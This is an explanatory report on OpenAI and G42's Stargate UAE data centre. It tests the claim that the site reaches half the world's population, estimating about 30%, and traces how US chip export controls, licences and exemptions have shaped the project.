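# Stargate UAE and the claim that it can reach half the world's population

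## What was announced, and where did the claim come from?

Stargate UAE is an AI data centre that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced it on 22 May 2025 together with G42 and four other companies. The planned cluster (a large number of chips wired to work together) is one gigawatt (GW), which is a measure of electrical power, not computing speed. Gigawatts can only be converted roughly into a number of chips. *How Stargate UAE outsizes the world's largest data centres*, in The National, gives about a million top-end Nvidia chips for one gigawatt, but about 2.5 million for five gigawatts, or half a million per gigawatt.

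OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that the site could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, and so reach up to half the world's population. The US government had published a version of this reach claim a week earlier, about a project five times as large.

### Stargate, OpenAI for Countries and the six companies

Stargate UAE takes its name from the Stargate Project, a company that OpenAI and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank announced in January 2025. The company intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025) lists its first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Stargate therefore had an Emirati investor before the UAE site was announced. By May OpenAI was using "Stargate" for its "AI infrastructure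 platform" in general, and it called the Abu Dhabi site the platform's first deployment abroad.

Stargate UAE was also the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, a programme of government partnerships that OpenAI (2025) had launched two weeks earlier. OpenAI offers each partner government help with building data centres in its own country, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and a national start-up fund. In return, the partner invests in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase. It presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian uses of the technology, although its first partner is a federation of hereditary monarchies. More recently, OpenAI has described a broader programme, led by the former British finance minister George Osborne, that also covers education, health, cybersecurity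 and disaster relief.

SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the text of the six companies' joint statement, gives the clearest account of who does what in Abu Dhabi. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 computers, for which the project needs US export licences. Cisco provides the networking and "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network. The companies name SoftBank as a partner but don't specify its task.

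G42 is the least familiar of the six outside the Gulf and the closest to a government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser, according to The National (2025). He also chairs the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology, where he helps set the policy under which G42 builds. He spoke for the UAE side in that role when the two governments presented the larger project.

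OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* sets out two investments: the 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI expected 200 megawatts (MW) of the cluster to go live in 2026 but gave no date for the other 800 MW, as the trade publication Capacity pointed out the next day.

OpenAI gave no price either. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) has the most detail on funding. Axios reported that the UAE would match each dollar it put into the Abu Dhabi project with another for AI infrastructure in the United States. An unnamed source told Axios that the total could reach $20 billion, with $8 to $10 billion going to each country. Within days, The National reported $20 billion as the cost of the Abu Dhabi cluster alone and credited the figure to OpenAI. If the Axios source was right, that is about double what the UAE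 would spend in Abu Dhabi. Both figures are early estimates, so neither should be given much weight.

### One gigawatt or five?

Stargate UAE is one part of a bigger site. On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two countries' presidents unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus, a plan for 5 GW of data centres on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus, and several American companies would help to operate it, with power from nuclear, solar and gas plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserves the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. OpenAI's announcement a week later concerned 1 GW of the five. (The larger plan is no longer firm: in September 2026 six people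 told Reuters that the UAE was revising it after the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).)

Reporters have from the start confused Stargate UAE, the 1 GW data centre that OpenAI is to run, with the whole 5 GW campus. On the day of the announcement, Varghese wrote in *Stargate UAE*, for the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, that the new data centre would "dwarf" the 1.2 GW that OpenAI planned for its first American campus in Abilene, Texas. The 5 GW campus would, but Stargate UAE itself is slightly smaller than Abilene. In February 2026, The National (2026) still referred to a "5-gigawatt Stargate AI campus".

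### How half the world came into it

The claim was first made about the campus, in a Commerce Department release of 15 May. The department wrote that American hyperscalers could use the campus as a regional base to offer "latency-friendly services" to "nearly half" of the world's population, the share it said lives within 3,200 km (2,000 miles) of the UAE. Latency is the delay between sending a request and receiving the reply. It grows with distance, so "latency-friendly" means roughly "close enough to feel quick".

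OpenAI changed most parts of that sentence a week later. It wrote that Stargate UAE "has the potential to provide AI infrastructure and compute capacity" within 2,000 miles, "reaching up to half the world's population". This version doesn't mention hyperscalers or latency. "Nearly half" became "up to half", which is weaker because any smaller share would strictly satisfy it, and "has the potential" weakens the claim further. The project shrank from five gigawatts to one, but the radius and the share of the world's population stayed practically the same.

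That last point is less suspicious than it looks, because the number of people inside a circle on a map depends on the circle's centre and radius, not on the amount of computing at the centre. A single server in Abu Dhabi would have the same half of the world around it. So the figure describes the location, not how many people the chips could serve at once or how many would want the service. The figure is OpenAI's own. In the joint statement issued the same day, all six companies promised "low latency inferencing" (inference means running a trained model to answer users) but did not mention a radius or a share of the world's population.

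Some press coverage dropped the qualifiers. *UAE-US AI Campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi* (Combs, 2025) kept both "nearly half" and the 3,200 km radius. On the first day, the UAE's state news agency used the Commerce Department's sentence but cut the end, which gave the radius; the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reproduces the agency's text. Capacity's *UAE, US launch 5GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi* (2025), published on 16 May, also omits the radius. A week later, Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* (2025) quoted OpenAI's sentence in full, including the word "potential".

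Other outlets strengthened the claim when they rephrased it. Khaleej Times, a Dubai daily, changed "has the potential to" to "is expected to". Digital Watch's *UAE to host world's biggest AI site outside the US* says the 5 GW of capacity "will enable it to serve half" the world, but that figure comes from geography, not electricity. Reports that copied the official wording were generally more accurate than those that paraphrased it. Leaving out the radius probably does the most damage, because readers need it to check the claim by counting the people inside the circle.

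G42 has since made its own versions of the claim. In a press release from the Davos meeting in January 2026 (G42, 2026), its chief executive, Peng Xiao, described how Abu Dhabi could reach "billions of users worldwide with ultra-low latency". A day later, Reddy (2026), in *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*, reported a Bloomberg Television interview in which Xiao was more exact, citing "nearly four billion people" in markets "from Singapore to Milan". Four billion is a little under half of humanity, which matches the earlier releases, but both cities are far outside a radius of 3,200 km. Milan is about 4,700 km from Abu Dhabi in a straight line, and Singapore about 5,900 km. A circle wide enough to include Singapore would hold many more people than the original one, yet Xiao gave about the same total. He was probably quoting a familiar number and choosing the cities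 as loose examples.

The closest thing to an explanation for the 2,000-mile radius is a remark in Gulf News' *The next global crisis?*. A G42 speaker said that a facility in the UAE could export the output of AI models to a radius of around 3,200 km (2,000 miles) at "sub 60 milliseconds in terms of latency", and that half the world's population lives within it. On this account, the radius is the distance within which replies arrive in under 60 milliseconds, but the speaker did not offer a measurement or explain why 60 milliseconds should be the limit. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, made a similar point to The National in May 2025, saying that the UAE "sits comfortably within the latency envelope that hyperscalers target", but he did not specify what latency they target.

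The population half of the claim is even less well documented. Neither the Commerce Department nor OpenAI named a dataset, a year or a method of counting, and G42 has not supplied one in its later versions. When Xiao's figure of four billion resurfaced in October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* included the caution that it was a potential reach, not a count of actual users or customers, and that the original report gave no methodology. That was still accurate seventeen months after the first release. The figure could still be right, and anyone with a population map can test it.

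### The free ChatGPT Plus story

A second claim from the same week, that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version of OpenAI's chatbot, spread faster but had less evidence. On 22 May Axios reported that the UAE would secure Plus subscriptions "for its entire population, making it the first country to do so". Varghese told Gulf News readers that all UAE residents would receive them.

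OpenAI had written, much more vaguely, that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", so that people across the country could use the company's technology. It did not mention Plus or a free subscription. Khaleej Times traced the rumour to this statement and asked OpenAI and G42 to clarify it. The newspaper also noted that people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, free or paid, so it is unclear what enabling it would change. OpenAI may have meant the adapted national version of ChatGPT that it offers to governments under OpenAI for Countries, though it did not make that link in its post.

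Corrections followed within a week. Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported on 28 May that, according to OpenAI, the agreement included no free subscriptions. On the same day, Republic World (2025) reported that OpenAI officials had said nothing in public about free premium access, so the denial may rest on a reading of the original post rather than a new statement. The German technology site heise online went further in *ChatGPT Plus for everyone*, saying the story was apparently a hoax. That is probably too strong, because Axios had interviewed an OpenAI vice-president for its article, and the article's phrase about the "first country" closely follows OpenAI's own. A misreading, or imprecise wording in a briefing, would explain the story without anyone having made it up.

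No public record shows that the UAE or OpenAI ever gave the whole population ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI's agreements since then have been with institutions. Its partnership with the Abu Dhabi government, which a senior official said began early in 2026, is meant to cut the time it takes to handle government paperwork from days to minutes (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). Further agreements on government services and education followed a meeting in early November between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, according to *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (The National, 2026).

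## Does half the world live within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi, and does the distance matter?

About 2.45 billion people live within 2,000 miles (3,219 km) of Abu Dhabi. That is roughly 30% of humanity, about 1.7 billion people short of half. The distance also matters less than the claim implies, because a data centre can serve anyone with an internet connection. The site's computing capacity limits how many people it can serve much more than distance does.

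### Counting the people inside the circle

The shortest route between two places on a globe follows a great circle, which is the line a taut string would take across the surface. Wilcox, in *What is the population of that region?*, measures it with the haversine formula, which treats the Earth as a perfect sphere and is accurate to within 1%:

$$d = 2R\,\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2}\right)+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}\right)}$$

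Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude and R is the Earth's average radius, 6,371 km.

Patna, a city in the Indian state of Bihar, lies at 25.59°N, 85.14°E, and Abu Dhabi lies at 24.45°N, 54.38°E. The latitudes are so close that the first term under the root is only 0.0001. The second is 0.910 × 0.902 × 0.0703, or 0.0577. The square root of the sum is 0.2405, its arcsine is 0.2429, and multiplying that by twice the Earth's radius gives about 3,095 km. Patna is therefore about 120 km inside the circle.

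Mumbai (2,000 km), Delhi (2,310 km), Cairo (2,370 km) and Addis Ababa (2,390 km) are well inside the 2,000-mile (3,220 km) radius. Istanbul and Chennai, both about 3,000 km away, are nearer the edge. Nairobi (3,430 km), Kolkata (3,460 km), Dhaka (3,650 km) and Moscow (3,740 km) are outside. Dhaka's exclusion affects the population total most, because all of Bangladesh, with 178 million people, is outside the radius.

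The country populations are the 2026 projections from the United Nations' World Population Prospects 2024, still the current edition, as listed in Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100*. Most countries are wholly inside or outside the circle, but its edge crosses eastern India at about 86°E, through Bihar, Jharkhand and Odisha, and leaves out nearly all of West Bengal and the whole north-east. About 84% of Indians lived west of that line at the 2011 census, the last that India completed. The table applies that share to India's population today and splits the other border countries by region in the same way.

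| Area | People inside, 2026 (millions) | Countries that the line splits |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,240 | 84% of the population inside |
| Rest of South Asia | 329 | About 80% of Nepal and the northern tip of Sri Lanka inside |
| North-east Africa | 338 | About 80% of Sudan, half of South Sudan and under a tenth of Kenya inside |
| Arab states in Asia, Israel and Cyprus | 214 | None |
| Iran and Turkey | 181 | None |
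| Central Asia and the Caucasus | 95 | About two-thirds of Kazakhstan inside |
| Russia, Ukraine and south-east Europe | 46 | Southern Russia, southern and eastern Ukraine, and edges of Greece, Bulgaria and Romania inside |
| China | 10 | Western Xinjiang and a sliver of Tibet inside |
| **Total** | **2,453** | **29.6% of 8.30 billion** |

The splits are rough, and the wars in Sudan and Ukraine have moved millions of people since those countries' last censuses. Only India's split is large enough to change the total noticeably. An error of two percentage points there would add or remove 30 million people. The UN's national figures are probably a bigger source of error, since several of these countries have not held a census for many years. A fair range is 2.35 to 2.55 billion people, or 28% to 31% of the world's population.

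Gridded population data would give a more precise answer. These datasets divide the Earth into small cells, about 5 km across in the data Wilcox used, and estimate the population of each. A program can then add up the cells inside a circle, regardless of borders. Visual Capitalist's *The Yuxi Circle* describes counts of this kind that the mapmaker Alasdair Rae made for circles with a 4,000 km radius around 1,500 cities. The circle around Cairo held 2.29 billion people in 2020, or 29% of the world's population, even though its area was about one and a half times that of OpenAI's circle.

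Years before the AI campus existed, Dubai's tourism office claimed that a third of the world's population, or over 2.5 billion people, was within four hours of the city, and two-thirds within eight (Visit Dubai, *Event planning*, 2020). An airliner covers about 3,300 km, or roughly 2,000 miles, in four hours, so the tourism office's figure for almost the same area was a third rather than half.

### Could any circle of this size hold half the world?

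Half the world probably doesn't live within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi, though a circle of that size centred elsewhere in Asia would come close to containing half. In 2013 a Reddit user named Ken Myers drew a circle with a radius of about 4,000 km on a flat map, centred it on the South China Sea, and pointed out that more people lived inside it than outside. In 2015 Danny Quah, an economist then at the London School of Economics, looked for the smallest circle on the globe that contains half of humanity. The circle he found had a radius of 3,300 km (about 2,050 miles) and was centred near Mong Khet, in Myanmar.

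On Quah's data, no circle with a 2,000-mile radius could have held half the world's population, because its radius is 81 km shorter than that of the smallest circle that did. But his population data had a resolution of 100 km, so a difference of 81 km is weak evidence.

A later calculation exceeds 2,000 miles by a wider margin. *Valeriepieris Circles for Spatial Data Analysis* (Arthur, 2023) divides the map into cells about 30 km across. Its program grows a circle around a starting point until it holds half the world's population, then moves the centre from cell to cell, shrinking the circle wherever a smaller one still holds half. The smallest circle it found has a radius of 3,386 km, which is 167 km (five or six cells) more than 2,000 miles. Its centre is in Yunnan, in south-west China, about 4,600 km from Abu Dhabi.

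The location matters much more than these margins. The smallest circle holds half the world's population because it covers northern India, southern China and most of South-East Asia. A circle around Abu Dhabi covers most of India but almost none of China, and much of the rest is desert and sea.

### Where might "half" have come from?

The U.S. Department of Commerce measured its 3,200 km from "the UAE", not from Abu Dhabi, so one could measure from the nearest point on the country's border. This extends the range about 200 km further into India and nearly 300 km further west. The area then includes Nairobi, the rest of Bihar and much of West Bengal, but Kolkata is still about 40 km outside. The population within range rises to roughly 2.7 billion, or a third of the world's population.

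Another possibility is that someone counted the whole population of every country the circle touches. Myers had added up whole nations in this way for his original map. For Abu Dhabi, this method gives 36% of the world's population without China and 53% with it. The total passes half only by including all 1.4 billion people in China, though about 10 million of them live inside the circle. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because the Commerce Department wrote "nearly half" and 53% is more than half.

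A mix-up of units would fit the numbers better. Extending the country-by-country count outwards shows that a circle around Abu Dhabi reaches half of humanity at a radius of about 5,000 km, or close to 3,200 miles, which takes in most of Germany, all of Italy and the Chinese city of Chengdu. If an early draft mistakenly gave this distance as "3,200 km", a later writer could have converted it to 2,000 miles without noticing the error. There is no direct evidence that this happened either, but it would explain the G42 chief executive's later version, since a circle that just reaches Milan holds close to the four billion people he cited.

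### How much does distance matter?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal therefore takes at least 16 milliseconds (ms) to cover 3,219 km, and 32 ms to go there and back. Real connections are slower because cables bend around coasts and borders, and the equipment along the way adds delay. The G42 speaker's figure of under 60 ms is plausible because it allows for a route nearly twice as long as the straight line.

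Whether being that close is useful depends on which data center people would otherwise use. Mumbai is about 14,200 km from OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, so a signal takes at least 142 ms to get there and back. A round trip to Abu Dhabi takes at least 20 ms. Someone in Mumbai would save around 120 ms, or an eighth of a second, on each exchange.

Hardly anyone typing a question to a chatbot would notice the distance. A chatbot commonly takes between a few tenths of a second and several seconds to begin its answer, and a model that reasons through a problem first can take minutes. Almost all of that wait comes from the computing, so a fast chip far away will often answer sooner than a busy one nearby. Distance to users doesn't matter when a company is training a model, because no user is waiting for an answer.

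Spoken conversation is more sensitive to delay. People typically leave a gap of about 200 ms between speakers. In May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could listen and talk, and reported an average response time of 320 ms. Adding 120 ms to that response time is enough to make a conversation feel slightly awkward.

The delay can also add up for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a long series of steps. If an agent has to exchange messages with the user's own computer 200 times, one after another, the longer route to Texas adds about 24 seconds. That is a nuisance in a two-minute task but trivial in a two-hour one. Developers can avoid most of this delay by running the agent's tools in the same data centre as the model.

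None of these uses has a cut-off at 2,000 miles. Kolkata is about 240 km outside the circle, which adds 2.4 ms to the minimum round trip. People there could use Stargate UAE about as well as people in Patna, which is inside it. People in both cities were using ChatGPT before the project existed.

### What does limit the number of users?

The first constraint is computing power. OpenAI says it had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025, and in October of that year Sam Altman said 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That is about 420 million weekly users per gigawatt. But OpenAI also uses its chips for training and research. If only half of the capacity was serving users, the ratio would be about 840 million per gigawatt.

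At those rates, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could serve about 85 to 170 million people a week, and the full gigawatt about 420 to 840 million. Those 840 million would be a third of the people inside the circle and a tenth of the world. To serve half the world, OpenAI would need roughly 5 to 10 GW, and the whole UAE–US AI Campus, as first planned, would be at the bottom of that range.

These estimates are accurate to the nearest few hundred million at best. They use year-old inputs and assume that people in the region would use ChatGPT as much as the average user did in 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, which raises the number of users a gigawatt can support, but agents that run for hours lower it, possibly by a lot. The estimates also assume that every chip serves ChatGPT users, although some of the capacity may go to training or to other customers.

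Some people inside the circle cannot use OpenAI's services, however close they are to the chips. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that accounts used from places not on its list can be blocked or suspended. OpenAI has a similar list for its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. Afghanistan, Azerbaijan and Bahrain are on both lists. *Countries where ChatGPT is banned in 2026*, a guide from the AI vendor Moveo.AI, names China, Russia, Iran and Syria among the countries whose governments block ChatGPT. Vendor guides are not the best evidence, and Syria's position could change now that the United States has lifted most of its sanctions. If all four countries remain closed, about 160 million people inside the circle are out of reach, including 93 million in Iran, just across the Gulf from Abu Dhabi.

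Lack of internet access excludes far more people. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, about a quarter of humanity. If the same share of people in the circle are offline, that is over 600 million. The number is probably higher, because the circle includes Ethiopia, Yemen, Afghanistan and Sudan, where internet use is far below the world average. Subtracting both groups leaves at most about 1.7 billion people who could open ChatGPT today, or a fifth of the world.

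Many people in the circle may end up using a data centre closer to home. India accounts for half of them, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed with the Indian conglomerate Tata to take 100 MW of data-centre capacity there, with the option of growing to 1 GW, which would match Stargate UAE. A data centre in India would normally be quicker to reach from Mumbai or Delhi than one in Abu Dhabi, and would let companies keep their data in the country.

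## Why does the project depend on US export controls?

Stargate UAE needs hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and the US government decides who in the UAE may have them. Until July 2026, sending these chips to the UAE required an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship controlled goods to a foreign buyer. G42, OpenAI and Oracle no longer need one. But G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027, when much of the site will probably still be empty.

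### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives each type of sensitive product a code. The most powerful AI chips are classified as 3A090.a, and a weaker class as 3A090.b. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. US rules also apply to chips from foreign factories if they rely on American technology, which includes Nvidia's chips made in Taiwan. BIS can approve a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions.

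The UAE needed licences for AI chips because the United States extended its chip controls from China to several dozen other countries in October 2023. The extension used existing country groups, and the UAE was in Country Group D:4, which concerns missile technology, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains.

Under a separate rule, a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips wherever it plans to use them, including at an office in Dubai. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023 and notes that BIS confirmed it in May 2026.

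### G42's ties to China

G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's parent, ByteDance. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company. G42 denied any connection with the Chinese government or military.

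By then G42 had begun to side with the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. Outsiders can't easily check how complete the break with China was, because G42 is privately held and publishes little about its customers.

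The UAE later made a similar promise for the whole country. According to The Straits Times, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology.

### The diffusion rule and the deal that followed

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The UAE was in the middle tier, where the basic limit per country was about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027.

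Stargate UAE would have been about forty times that limit. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a tracker that uses satellite images and company disclosures, estimates that the finished site will match the computing power of about two million H100s. Companies that passed a security review could have exceeded the basic limit, but even a large American cloud company could have put no more than 7% of its AI computing in any one middle-tier country.

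The Trump administration told officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the rule, two days before companies were supposed to start complying. On 15 May, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus. The withdrawal removed the ceiling on chips, but the UAE still needed licences under the 2023 controls, so the number was left for the two governments to negotiate.

The United States and the UAE negotiated under a new framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In its release on the campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the UAE would take "stringent measures" against diversion, which means chips reaching people the United States has not approved. It also wrote that the two governments would strengthen know-your-customer checks, which require a data centre, like a bank, to establish who its customers are and who owns them.

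The most concrete safeguard is reserving the computing for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. This excludes Chinese firms unless an approved provider rents computing to them, which the customer checks are meant to detect. But the release included no inspection schedule or penalty for breaking the promises.

### From a quota to an exemption

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Epoch AI also cites reports of 100,000 chips a year for G42, Oracle or both. The National's ratios imply that a gigawatt needs 500,000 to 1 million chips, so filling Stargate UAE at 100,000 chips a year would take five to ten years. To finish sooner, the partners would have needed part of the other American companies' share or a bigger quota.

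The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that US officials were holding up the chip deal because they feared that chips would reach China. By early October, the newspaper reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to settle its promised investments in the United States first. Bloomberg then reported that BIS had issued licences after the UAE made firm plans to match the chip purchases with investments in the United States. The licences covered American companies' projects but excluded G42.

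Microsoft had its own licences to ship chips to its data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 it disclosed that the Trump administration had cleared it in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, on top of 21,500 from the Biden years. These chips do not count towards Stargate UAE, although Microsoft uses its UAE chips to run OpenAI's models, among others.

On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The American Bazaar called this a reversal, because Washington had previously opposed selling chips directly to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf.

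The department did not tie the approval to a particular site. But Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, so the 35,000 approved chips could have gone there. They would use roughly 35 to 70 MW, at most about a third of the project's first 200 MW.

The largest change came on 10 July 2026, when BIS took the UAE off the missile list and moved it to Country Group A:5, alongside NATO members and other close allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Freifeld noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) that the UAE is the only country in the group outside the international export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

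Some reports gave the impression that the whole country could now buy AI chips freely. As Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out, the benefits go to recipients that BIS has approved by name. For AI chips, the rule exempts:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42
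- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Stargate UAE fits this condition well because G42 is building the site for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, though the quota may remain in the framework between the two governments. MGX, Stargate's Emirati shareholder, is not on the list, but BIS intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving it.

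The investment promises are still part of the deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its announcement of the rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they first become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define. They can apply to stay on the list. The Commerce Secretary would then decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences, has no formal role in that decision.

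Epoch AI doesn't expect the full gigawatt until January 2028, so G42 would have to import most of the chips after its exemption ends. If G42 lost its place on the list, the partners could apply for ordinary licences or perhaps have Oracle or OpenAI take delivery instead. Either option would probably cause some delay.

### Does the November 2026 rule affect the site?

The newest US rule applies to Stargate UAE but will probably change little there. It concerns Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad instead of buying them. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers who could not have bought the chips themselves. Under a narrow exception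 from May 2025, a supplier could need a licence if it knew that a Chinese company would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that provides a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. G42, OpenAI and Oracle all have to comply, and the July exemption gives no protection because it does not override controls based on how the buyer uses the chips.

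The threshold for "significant" is quite low, at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals around 760 H100s. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to have the computing power of 253,000 H100s. A Chinese customer could therefore rent only 0.3% of it before someone needed a licence.

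The rule also applies if a Chinese customer arrives after the chips are in place. Morrison Foerster warns that companies may have to add up the computing they provide across linked data centres. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, are exempt.

The site was never meant to serve Chinese companies, and OpenAI does not offer services in China, so the main practical effect is more checking, especially for hidden Chinese ownership. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there too high. The UAE is not one of these five countries.

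### Is it wise to put the chips there?

Supporters argue that the Gulf states will build large AI data centres anyway, and that the United States is better off if they run on American chips under American conditions. The Middle East Institute calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). The best evidence for the policy is that G42 gave up Chinese hardware and investments when it wanted American technology, which suggests that control over access to chips gives Washington influence.

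Speed is also an argument for building in the UAE. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the economics of data centres and ranked the UAE at the top alongside the United States, largely because big projects move quickly in the UAE. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime.

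The claim that China would otherwise have supplied the Gulf is weaker. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. At the time, Huawei could not have equipped a campus of this size. It may be able to in a few years, so the argument supports building a long-term relationship more than it supports hurrying.

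Critics worry most often about diversion. The UAE is a trading hub through which smugglers have moved goods to Russia and Iran, and BIS keeps an officer there to watch for illegal re-exports. Public evidence that AI chips have been diverted through the UAE is limited. In January 2025 Reuters cited an unnamed source who said that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to several countries, including the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, mentioned "reported concerns" about diversion when she attacked the July 2026 rule, but she cited no particular case. There is no public evidence that G42 has diverted any of the chips it received under these approvals.

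Chips would also be hard to steal from Stargate UAE, because its GB300s come in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, and inspectors can count them. A small reseller with a few crates of servers is a more likely source of smuggled chips, and the July rule keeps the licence requirement for such companies.

Theft of model weights is harder to rule out. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. OpenAI has to load its weights onto the chips in Abu Dhabi to serve users from there. The diffusion rule would have put export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the November 2026 rule abolished that control category. The security of the weights now depends mainly on the companies' own protections and on any conditions the US government has set in private.

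The broadest objection is political. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that the countries that host AI infrastructure will help decide who controls AI and how people use it, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. OpenAI would control its own models in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE government would control the land and electricity, and a company chaired by the country's national security adviser would probably own the chips. If relations worsened, the US government could refuse to send more chips but would have much less power over those already there.

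### The Trump family's crypto company

Some critics also suspect that private business influenced the chip policy. At the end of January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, for $500 million. They signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, which later used World Liberty's digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

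Warren called the July 2026 rule "corrupt" and asked for Lutnick and Kessler to testify about it. Citing Trump's latest financial disclosure, she also said he had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake. World Liberty has denied that the investment was related to chips. Trump told reporters in February that he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business.

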